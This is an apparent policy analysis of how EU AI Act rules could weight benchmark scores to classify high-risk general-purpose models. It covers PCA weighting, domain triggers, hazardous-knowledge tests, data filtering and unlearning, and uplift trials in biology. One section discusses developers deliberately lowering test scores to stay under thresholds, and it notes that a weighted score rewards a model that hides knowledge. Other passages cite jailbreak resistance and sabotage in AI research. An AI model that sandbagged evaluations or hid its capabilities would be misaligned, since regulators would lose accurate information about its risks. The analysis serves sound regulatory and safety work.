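| o1-mini | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| o1 | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |

The same models pass under all three averages at each of three thresholds. Eight of the 15 models pass at 3.5, four pass at 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 passes at 4.5. Burden and colleagues therefore conclude that one may as well use the arithmetic mean, since it is the simplest.

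The averages agree because each model's abilities are at similar levels, so penalising weak spots changes the result little. Fourati's averages for GPT-5 were far apart because they included the model's score of zero for long-term memory storage. Burden and colleagues' four domains leave out the things language models are worst at, so their finding reflects the choice of domains as much as the behaviour of the averages.

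It would also be a mistake to extend the finding to narrow systems, because the sample contains none. Under the protocol, the evaluator excludes any model that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, which would presumably rule out a tool that only predicts the effects of mutations. Even among the language models, the pattern is weaker for o1, the strongest in the sample. When scores are fairly close together, the gap between the arithmetic and harmonic means is roughly the variance of the scores divided by their mean. GPT-4o's gap of 0.06 implies a standard deviation of about half a level across its abilities. The gap for o1 is 0.14, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 0.9 of a level, so weights would make more difference to o1 than to GPT-4o.

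The choice of threshold matters far more than the choice of formula. Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as a level that fits regulators' expectations and captures models people intuitively regard as general-purpose, such as GPT-4o. But all three of GPT-4o's means are slightly below 4.0, so a strict reading would exclude it. The Act's Recital 98 is much more inclusive, treating a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale, as showing significant generality. LLaMA-3.2-1B is about that size and scores only 1.61.

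The breadth count is more sensitive. If a model has to pass in every domain, the number of models that qualify falls quickly as the pass mark rises, and requiring one domain more or fewer changes whether several models qualify. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three passes out of four as one possibility, because even the best models have an occasional blind spot. If the count were used in a rule to restrict general systems, allowing one failure would also prevent a developer from escaping the rule by deliberately weakening a single ability.

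### Weights from principal component analysis

The stricter legal class needs a different test, one that identifies the most capable models. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, build one from ordinary benchmarks and let a statistical technique, principal component analysis, choose the weights. They demonstrate it on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the most difficult level of a mathematics test called MATH, and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The method works as follows:

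1. Put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark with widely scattered scores does not dominate.
3. Find the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model, keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. This sum is the first principal component. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret it as general capability.
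4. Convert the weights back so that they apply to the original scores.
5. Compare each model's total with the total of a reference model chosen by the regulator.

With scores running from 0 to 1, the result was:

total = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

They used GPT-4o as the reference model for illustration and set the threshold at its total of 0.99. By July 2025, they already thought o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

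On the standardised scale, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights: 0.264 for MMLU-Pro, 0.251 each for GPQA-diamond and MATH, and 0.233 for HumanEval. The weights differ more on the original scale. GPQA-diamond scores varied least, so dividing by their spread makes each point count for more, and one point there offsets 1.65 points on HumanEval. The first component accounts for 69% of the variance in the standardised scores, and the next two account for 18% and 6%. A single number therefore describes most of the differences between these models but leaves out almost a third of the variance.

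A weight obtained this way reflects how closely a benchmark's scores move with the others, not how dangerous the domain is. Suppose a regulator adds a biology test to three general tests. The general tests correlate at 0.8 with one another but at only 0.2 with biology. Principal component analysis would then give each general test a weight of about 0.30 and biology about 0.11. General scores barely predict biology scores in this case, so the biology test adds the most information but gets the least weight.

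Conversely, similar tests raise each other's weights, which is a form of double counting. The full set of benchmarks that Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend also includes SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software, and MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. Half of the six would then depend on programming. Someone worried about automated AI research might welcome that, but it would be a side effect of which benchmarks were available. Hobbhahn and colleagues recognize that the results depend on which benchmarks are selected. They warn that mathematics alone would not capture general ability, and that coding benchmarks would not help assess biology.

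They also checked how stable the ranking of the 33 models was. Their rank correlations imply that, of the 528 possible pairs of models, removing any one benchmark reversed at most 23 and removing two reversed at most 53. They consider this robust enough for practical purposes. However, the models ranged from very weak to the best of early 2025, and most pairs in such a group are easy to order. A legal threshold only has to separate the models near it, where small changes matter.

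### Weights chosen by an authority

Hobbhahn and colleagues also describe a simpler version that leaves all scores between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average. The weights can come from principal component analysis, or the enforcement authority can set them by how important it considers each benchmark, perhaps using expert consensus. This second option, which they describe in only a few lines, would allow weighting by risk. For example, the authority could add a virology benchmark and give it most of the weight if it judged that benchmark the most important.

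They do not try unequal weights, but their published scores make this easy. The next table uses mathematics as a stand-in for a dangerous domain. It shows two totals, one with each of the four benchmarks weighted 0.25 and one with mathematics weighted 0.7 and the other three 0.1 each.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Equal weights | Mathematics at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
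| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | 0.638 | 0.541 |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.635 | 0.587 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.632 | 0.444 | 0.521 | 0.878 | 0.619 | 0.560 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.083 | 0.393 | 0.733 | 0.152 | 0.340 | 0.576 |

With equal weights, Mistral Large scores just below GPT-4o, so the rule does not apply to it. With a weight of 0.7 on mathematics, it scores clearly above GPT-4o and the rule applies. A much smaller increase is enough, since Mistral Large overtakes GPT-4o once mathematics has slightly more than 28% of the total weight instead of 25%. A company in this position would have a strong reason to challenge the weight, and the authority would have to explain why 30% was right rather than 27%.

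Giving a test more weight also makes its errors matter more, so the regulator has to run it more carefully. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, scored 73% on the hardest mathematics questions. This is almost certainly an error, because the model did worse on MMLU-Pro than random guessing among ten options would. Hobbhahn and colleagues call their data a mock example and warn of such cases. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, came near the bottom because it kept running out of space before giving an answer. With equal weights, Llama 2 7B stays far below the threshold despite the error, but with mathematics at 0.7, the error alone is enough to classify it among the most advanced models.

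The proposal also has a filter that would catch this error. To save money, developers would run MMLU-Pro first and stop if the model scored below 65%. The next step would require at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH. All three thresholds are illustrative. Testing would stop at MMLU-Pro for both Llama 2 7B and GPT-4o mini. It would also stop there for a virology specialist with poor general knowledge, so developers would never apply the heavy weight meant to detect such a model. This adds to the 1/k limit on how many domains can trigger a weighted average by themselves.

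The law defines high-impact capabilities as those of the most advanced models, so Hobbhahn and colleagues would update the threshold every six months, and some models would drop out of the class as it rose. This makes more sense for measuring which models are at the frontier than for measuring danger, since a model that can help an amateur make a pathogen does not become safer when newer models are better at it. A risk-weighted score would need a fixed threshold, or one that moved only when society's defences changed.

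### How a heavy weight changes the incentive to underperform

Companies normally want high benchmark scores, but a threshold gives some of them a reason to want low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider a developer that makes its model worse at everything, and one that makes it worse only at the benchmark where a lower score reduces the total most. A developer could also leave the model unchanged and test it badly. That would be easier with tests of AI agents, where results depend heavily on the software and tools around the model, than with question-and-answer tests that follow a fixed procedure.

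Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several defences. The rules could forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. The authority could look for violations with statistical checks and whistleblower reports, and keep some test questions secret. If the authority got a substantially better result than the developer with the same method, the authority's result would count. They also rely on developers' concern for their reputation, because customers will take a low score as a sign of a bad product.

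With equal weights, no benchmark is a much better target than the others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also in the data, averages 0.710, compared with GPT-4o's 0.638. To get it under the threshold by lowering its score on one benchmark, Anthropic would have had to cut that score by 29 percentage points, which customers would notice. With a weight of 0.7 on mathematics, a 12-point drop in the mathematics score, from 57% to just under 45%, would be enough.

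Reputation also gives companies less reason to avoid low scores in the domains that would get the heaviest weights. Customers pay for models that are good at mathematics and programming, but few would leave over a poor score in virology, and a company might even advertise that score as evidence of safety.

Some of this pressure would be useful. If a developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens from the training data and this really reduced the model's knowledge, the risk would fall. But a weighted score rewards a model that hides its knowledge just as much as one that lacks it.

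A domain trigger doesn't remove the temptation to lower scores. A developer whose model is slightly over a biology trigger needs to lower only that one score, so the incentive is at least as concentrated as under a heavy weight. But the regulator knows which result to distrust and can focus on secret questions and independent testing in biology.

### A dual trigger

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that no measure of general capability is sufficient. A highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and a model well behind the frontier could still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. Vanschoren, who also co-wrote the study on principal component analysis, proposes a "dual trigger" that combines general capability with tests for specific risks. The paper reports no trial of its own on real models.

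The specific risks are the four in a draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The first three roughly match the domains usually singled out, but loss of control is listed instead of AI research.

Vanschoren doesn't make it entirely clear how the two halves would combine. He recommends classifying models on "a combination" of general capability and harmful tendencies, which could mean that a model must have both. But his argument that a weaker model can be dangerous only makes sense if either is enough on its own, which would make the proposal close to a breadth threshold plus domain triggers.

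Vanschoren proposes testing models in two tiers to limit the cost. Tier 1 applies a cheap set of general benchmarks to every general-purpose model, along with efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control, perhaps using simulated conversations. A model that falls below the minimum general capability and shows no warning signs in those two areas is normally exempt from further testing. Tier 2 applies more rigorous tests for particular risks, including CBRN weapons and cyber offence, to the remaining models.

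The exemption is the weak point, because it can let through a small model with a dangerous specialty. A developer might, for example, train a small chatbot further on virology. If its general scores are poor, it doesn't manipulate anyone and it shows no sign of escaping control, Tier 1 doesn't flag it, so it never takes the Tier 2 test that would reveal its dangerous skill. A small model trained to find software vulnerabilities could get through in the same way. Vanschoren uses exactly this kind of case to argue against relying on general capability.

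Models designed for or deployed in highly sensitive domains are an exception and go to Tier 2 whatever their general scores. The exception might apply to the virology chatbot if its developer sold it to laboratories. But Vanschoren's examples are medical diagnostics and critical infrastructure, where the worry is often that a system will fail, and a model sold as a programming assistant wouldn't obviously qualify. The exception also depends on a model's stated purpose or known use. If a developer lets anyone download the model, a later user can put it to a purpose the developer never mentioned.

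Adding a short biology test and a short cyber test to Tier 1 would close most of this gap. Vanschoren's survey of the field suggests this is feasible. He describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature, yet Tier 1 omits it while including tests for manipulation and loss of control, which he describes as being at an early stage. For biological and chemical weapons, he mentions several projects, including AILuminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons that covers 12 hazards. Short tests would produce some false alarms, but these would only lead to a better test.

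AILuminate tests a model's behaviour, specifically how well it resists prompts designed to make it produce dangerous or illegal material. Vanschoren reports that many models fail more than 10% of the time. A model with extensive knowledge of pathogens can still pass by refusing to answer, and someone who has a copy of the model may be able to train the refusals away. A trigger based on refusals would reward developers for adding safeguards, which is good for a model that stays on the company's own servers. For a model that anyone can download, the trigger should depend on what the model can do without its safeguards.

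### What the Commission had adopted by December 2026

There is no public sign that the Commission has adopted any of these methods. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the criteria in Annex XIII still have no weights. The Commission could change this without a new law, because Article 51 lets it amend the thresholds and add benchmarks through a form of secondary legislation called delegated acts.

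The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and an open letter in which civil society groups complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, similarly finds that the meaning of "frontier" still depends partly on developers' own criteria.

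In February, Knowledge4Policy's *New paper in Science* (2026) announced a paper on how to get useful information about risk without imposing an excessive burden. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre contributed to it. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' views on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

For now, the automatic part of the classification depends on computation, and no domain counts for more than another. The Commission could still designate a model partly because of a dangerous skill, since Annex XIII lets it consider capability evaluations. But it would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Act doesn't specify how much one skill can contribute to that finding.

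## How far general ability predicts dangerous ability

The EU AI Act uses training computation as a stand-in for capability. A regulator could also use general capability as a stand-in for danger. If a model's skill in biology, cyber offence, persuasion and AI research always rose in line with its other skills, an unweighted breadth score would identify the most dangerous systems, and risk weights and domain triggers would add nothing.

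Correlational studies comparing many models on many tests mostly find that a model that is good at one thing is good at the rest. Other researchers try to remove a single subject from a model, and find that it can lose most of its knowledge of a dangerous part of biology and keep nearly everything else.

### The general factor in language models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor, the statistical component that the scores share. The average correlation between tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores.

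Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, looked for the same pattern across 29 language models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, but three factors fitted the scores better than one: comprehension, reasoning, and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). The three factors overlapped, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, for instance. Models with extra training in following instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling, an early sign that a developer's choices can push two abilities in opposite directions. The statistical fit was poor with so few models.

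Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a stronger general factor in a much larger sample of 591 models, using 12 tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, both higher than in humans. Scores on health science correlated at 0.98 with scores on law and ethics. Ilić and Gignac think the narrow choice of tests, none of which covered spatial ability, may have inflated the result.

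Both studies used tests of short questions, but a cyberattack or a research project takes many steps. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) found that the link extends to longer work. Across about 100 public models, a few underlying capabilities explained most results, and simple tests accurately predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents.

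Later work has not settled how many factors there are. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that a single factor explains 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks, but *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) finds several stable skills. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, the first component explains only about half the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) studied 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. One component explained 90% of the variance in a core set of tests, yet scores on coding and difficult knowledge questions had a correlation of just 0.04.

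The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to the mix of models, which changes over time, and to benchmark sets that are too narrow. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks (0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories). But it warns that the range of release dates affects these figures, because models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test.

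### Tests of hazardous knowledge

None of these studies was designed to measure danger. The usual test for that is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024). It has about 1,270 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 410 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The biology questions cover knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what someone making a weapon would need.

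Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether dozens of safety tests, including WMDP, measure anything beyond general ability. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. They combined 12 ordinary benchmarks into a capability score using principal component analysis, as Hobbhahn and colleagues later did. The score captured 71% of the variance in results across 26 chat models. They then calculated its rank correlation with each safety test. They treat lower WMDP scores as safer, so their published correlations for WMDP are negative. With the sign reversed, general capability had a correlation of 0.875 with biosecurity knowledge, 0.811 with chemical security and 0.860 with cybersecurity.

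These figures are about what an ordinary test would show, so in these models, knowledge of dangerous biology tracked general ability about as closely as other knowledge did. A component that explains 71% of the variance in a set of benchmarks has a correlation of about 0.84, the square root of 0.71, with a typical benchmark in the set.

Ren and colleagues also measured how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The correlations between this resistance and capability ranged from −0.28 to −0.43, so the more capable models tended to resist slightly less well. General ability predicted models' knowledge much better than their resistance to jailbreaks.

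The models range from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open models of 2024. This wide range inflates the WMDP correlations, much as it made Hobbhahn and colleagues' ranking look stable. If general ability and biosecurity knowledge have a linear relationship with the same scatter at every level, and the models near the threshold vary only a quarter as much in general ability as the whole sample, the correlation drops from 0.875 to about 0.41. General ability would then be a poor guide to which of those models knew the most about pathogens.

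### Hidden proxies

Sometimes a hidden proxy is an ingredient of a dangerous ability, so no AI system can have the dangerous ability without it. In other cases it only predicts the dangerous ability, because developers tend to improve both at once. Only the second kind of proxy stops working when a developer starts to treat the two abilities differently.

Cyber offence requires coding skill, because an attacker has to read software, understand how it fails and write a program that exploits the failure. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and concluded that this ability was probably a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to Developments Today, in *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives and measured performance*.

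General scores can miss a jump in cyber ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index measures general ability by combining dozens of benchmarks, but almost none of them test cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. Epoch had to add 34 more benchmarks to build a cyber index. An earlier version of that index, in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber scores, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The lead was clearest in writing exploits. Epoch could not tell how much of the apparent gain in finding flaws came from companies spending more money on the search.

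In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete alone was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models AISI tested exceeded both trends. A regulator who worked out in 2025 which coding score corresponds to a dangerous level of cyber skill would have had to recheck it within months.

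Coding is also part of AI research, since researchers spend much of their time writing programs and running experiments. But they must judge which experiments are worth running, and a model that codes well may not judge this well. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) compares ten models' scores at predicting the results of six AI experiments with their scores on Epoch's index. The correlation is 0.51, or 0.86 without OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which predicted worse than its index score implied.

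In biology, the ordinary-looking skill is laboratory troubleshooting, which means working out why an experiment failed. Biologists do this every day, and an amateur trying to grow a pathogen would need the same help. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tests it with 200 questions on molecular biology. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives the result for a model that Meta built for programming. It did about as well as the median expert biologist answering questions in their own field, and no better than open models of similar ability. A developer can therefore produce a competent laboratory adviser while trying to build something else. (Whether a good score means that an amateur would succeed at the bench is a matter for controlled trials.)

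Skill in conversation is the likely proxy for persuasion. On Chatbot Arena, people talk to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Ren and colleagues found that general capability has a correlation of 0.62 with these ratings and 0.79 with scores on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.93 between Chatbot Arena ratings and Epoch's index. But people can like an answer without changing their minds, so these figures link general ability to pleasing conversation and only indirectly to persuasion.

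### Extra weight for generalists and specialists

These correlations limit how much risk weights can change the ranking of models. In the ten-domain example from earlier, each of four dangerous domains has a weight of 0.2 and each of the other six has 0.033. If scores in every domain have the same spread and every pair of domains has a correlation of 0.73, the median that Epoch found, the weighted total has a correlation of 0.99 with a plain average. Giving biology six times the weight of law would therefore leave the ranking almost unchanged. If the domains were unrelated, the weighted total's correlation with the plain average would be 0.77, and the weights would matter much more.

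Weights could still decide a few cases close to the threshold. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that, through most generations, Anthropic's models have done better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general scores imply. If a breadth score gave more weight to cyber offence and AI research, a Claude model would probably be restricted slightly sooner than a rival with the same average. But the gaps are modest. For Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score was within one point of the general score, on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150.

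The figure of 0.99 applies only to systems like those in the samples. Almost all of these are general language models, as in Burden and colleagues' sample. *Frontier Lag* quotes Epoch's warning that narrower models "may receive low ECI scores, despite being very capable within their domain".

Biological models are the clearest case of models that may be dangerous without being general. Evo 2 works with DNA sequences and ESM3 with proteins, so neither could take most of the tests used to compute a breadth score. Their developers still considered them risky enough to limit their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. The developers of ESM3's open version left out a large set of viral proteins.

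### Removing one subject from a model

A correlation between two abilities cannot show whether they have to go together. To find that out, researchers have to change one and see what happens to the other.

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from all the data. For the others, they first removed documents likely to teach knowledge related to biological weapons. A simple program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list, and these documents made up about 8% of the main training data. The strong filter removed everything flagged. A weaker version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the final phase of training and put back the harmless ones, so it removed 5% of that phase's data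 instead of 9%. The filtering, including the classifier, took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then had to measure what the filtered models still knew. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version of the test that didn't list the options. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no overall decline on general tests of common sense, reading, and 53 academic subjects outside biology.

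The removal was fairly durable. Someone with a copy of a model can train it further on the missing subject, but the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. O'Brien and colleagues do not consider that a high barrier in absolute terms, although good training material on real weapons might be hard to obtain.

Filtering also left the ability to use new information intact. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. If a regulator tested such a model without a search tool, it might score much lower than it would for users who had one.

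Unlearning is an alternative that takes fewer resources: developers train a model on everything, then try to suppress the unwanted knowledge. Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) along with WMDP. RMU disrupts the model's internal response to text on the dangerous subject while keeping its response to other text steady. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that RMU lowered WMDP scores and largely preserved general ability, but cautions that a lower score does not prove that the capability is gone.

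Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, show how large the difference can be. Like several groups, they removed medicine as a stand-in for weapons, since small models know too little about weapons for anyone to measure a loss. Biology was the neighbouring subject that they wanted to keep. They compared four methods:

- removing the 20% of the training text with the most medical content;
- removing individual medical words instead of whole documents;
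- removing documents and then applying RMU;
- removing documents and, at intervals during training, adjusting the model to make it worse at predicting medical text.

The table gives their results for models with about a billion parameters. The first three columns of numbers show how much worse each model was at predicting correct answers than a model trained on everything. The last column shows how much retraining it took to restore the model's performance on medical text, relative to document filtering, which is set to 1.

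| Method | Medicine | Biology | General subjects | Retraining needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 1 |
| Filtering words | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during training | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 20.4 |

Every method damaged knowledge of biology but spared general subjects. Document filtering did about a third as much damage to biology as to medicine. Suppression during training was more precise, lowering that ratio to about a seventh. RMU did the most immediate harm to medical knowledge, so a biology trigger based on ordinary test scores would wrongly rate that model the safest of the four. Restoring its knowledge took only one and a half times as much retraining as it did after filtering alone.

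Other experiments point the same way:

- Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed material on CBRN weapons at Anthropic. The model lost about a third of its margin over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge and kept its useful abilities, so the removal was real but far from complete.
- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered out medical words and got models that scored around chance on medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. An unfiltered model could match their largest model's grasp of medical text with about a 7,000th of the training computation.
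- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to confine biology from Wikipedia to a chosen set of a model's parameters, which the developer can then delete. It damaged other knowledge less than filtering did for the same effect on biology, at some cost in computation.
- Anthropic tested a related method, GRAM, which puts each dual-use subject (one with both harmless and dangerous uses) in a module of its own. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject, and general performance did not suffer.

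With a design like GRAM, a company could give trusted laboratories a version that includes the biology module and sell everyone else a version without it. The two versions would have nearly the same breadth score, so a regulator would need to run the biology test on each.

All these models are small by current standards. The largest in Anthropic's experiment had 5 billion parameters, and the largest in Rathi and Radford's had 1.8 billion. So far, filtering, suppression and GRAM have all had more effect as models grew, although larger models might be expected to work out the missing facts from what remains. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the frontier. Several leading companies have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that, as of 2025, none had given precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

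There is less evidence about specialised biological models. Training Evo 2 further on the viral genomes excluded from its original training data can improve some of its dual-use abilities. But there is no unfiltered version to compare it with, so nobody knows how much the exclusion reduced those abilities.

### Why the correlations and the experiments disagree

Epoch's essay on "Claudiness" describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, so a developer who raises it improves the model at all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Anthropic's models are strong at programming but were for a long time less impressive at advanced mathematics, which the author takes as weak evidence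 for the contingent world.

The filtering experiments are stronger evidence because they change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Most language models learn from much the same text, and bigger models learn more from it in every subject. Their knowledge of biology, law and history therefore rises together, even if none of these subjects depends on the others. When a developer removes one subject from the training text, knowledge of that subject no longer rises with the rest.

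A change to one model can eliminate the correlation between general ability and dangerous ability. Suppose five models rank in the same order in general ability and in biology, so that the rank correlation is 1. The developer of the strongest model then filters out biology, and the model drops to last place in that subject. The rank correlation falls to zero, even though only one model has changed, and only in biology. The high correlations that Ren and colleagues found in 2024 partly reflect how few developers were doing this effectively.

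The experiments partly support the view that dangerous ability follows from general ability, since models trained on filtered data could still understand a biology paper when given one. Dangerous competence seems to need both specific knowledge, which a developer can withhold, and general reasoning, which transfers between subjects. How far a dangerous domain can be separated from the rest depends on how much it relies on each.

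A developer that removes a model's dangerous biology capabilities would get credit under a biology trigger but not under a breadth threshold, because the removal hardly changes the model's average score.

### Which dangerous domains can be separated

Of the four domains, biology looks the easiest to separate from general ability. Much of the danger lies in precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and the experiments on biology and medicine consistently show that a model can do without them. Removing them mainly weakens the model in neighbouring subjects, which matters to a company that sells to hospitals or drug developers. Chemistry may be similar, but the evidence is thinner because Chen and colleagues removed all the CBRN material together.

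Cyber offence is harder to separate from general ability. A developer could remove descriptions of known attacks from the training data, and unlearning can lower scores on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. But Mythos Preview was worrying because it could write working exploits, which requires programming and reasoning skills that customers pay for. A model that could not find flaws in other people's software would also be less useful to defenders looking for flaws in their own. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes many cyber capabilities as inherently dual-use and tells companies to weigh the benefit to defenders.

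For AI research, it is difficult to say what a developer would remove. Machine learning papers are an obvious candidate, but a model strong in programming and mathematics could read them when needed, much as O'Brien and colleagues' models used passages on biology. A trigger for AI research would therefore tend to catch the same systems as a high breadth threshold. It could still be useful because it would test for the ability directly instead of inferring it from an average, and GPT-6 Astra's weak predictions suggest that the ability and the average can diverge at the top of the range.

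There is least evidence about persuasion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for knowledge but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. In the studies they review, models trained without toxic text sometimes became easier to trick. Persuasion isn't clearly knowledge or a tendency, but it seems to depend on explaining things clearly, knowing a lot and understanding what other people think, all of which a good assistant needs. Rathi and Radford say they would like a model that writes good prose and cannot run a disinformation campaign, but their experiments were on medicine, where it is much easier to tell which text to leave out.

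## Controlled trials in biology, persuasion, cyber offence and AI research

With a risk weight, every extra point in a domain counts as the same amount of added harm. Even a perfect virology test could not confirm this, because the harm depends on what people manage to do with the system's help. Researchers can check part of the link between scores and harm with a randomised controlled trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI and compare the results. The groups are alike on average except for their access to AI, so a large enough difference in results can be attributed to the AI.

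These trials measure uplift, although *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label because it implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support. In one well-known trial, for example, AI made people slower. The trials also don't measure harm itself, because researchers can't have participants carry out real attacks. They measure proxies instead, such as whether participants can finish a laboratory task or change a stranger's opinion.

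### Obstacles on the way to harm

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, explains why an impressive score can mean little. Musheno considers a skill dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. He considers it significantly dangerous when it allows more people to cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or easier to conceal.

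Musheno compares the route to a ladder that leads up to a gate, the point where the harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The rungs include expertise, money, equipment, materials and access. Everyone starts with some rungs in place, and AI can add others. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges, but it could take a state with a civil nuclear industry much further, because that state already has many of the other rungs.

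This is why harm can jump at particular levels of ability. Suppose a would-be hacker lacks the knowledge of what to attack, the skill to write the code, and the ability to link the steps into a complete attack. A model that supplies only the first, or only the first two, will gain points on a cyber test, but the attack still fails. Once a model supplies all three, the chance of success jumps, even if the model's score has risen by no more than it did before. The jump may come at a lower score for a professional programmer, who can already write the code.

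### Biology

Written tests were the first cause for alarm. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, has 279 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, and excludes explicitly hazardous material. Specialists got only 21.1% right on the part that doesn't require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

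AI also helps novices a great deal with written work. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices several sets of biosecurity questions, including the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with language models were roughly four times as accurate as those without, and outperformed experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. CSIS cites another study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol compared with people who had only the internet.

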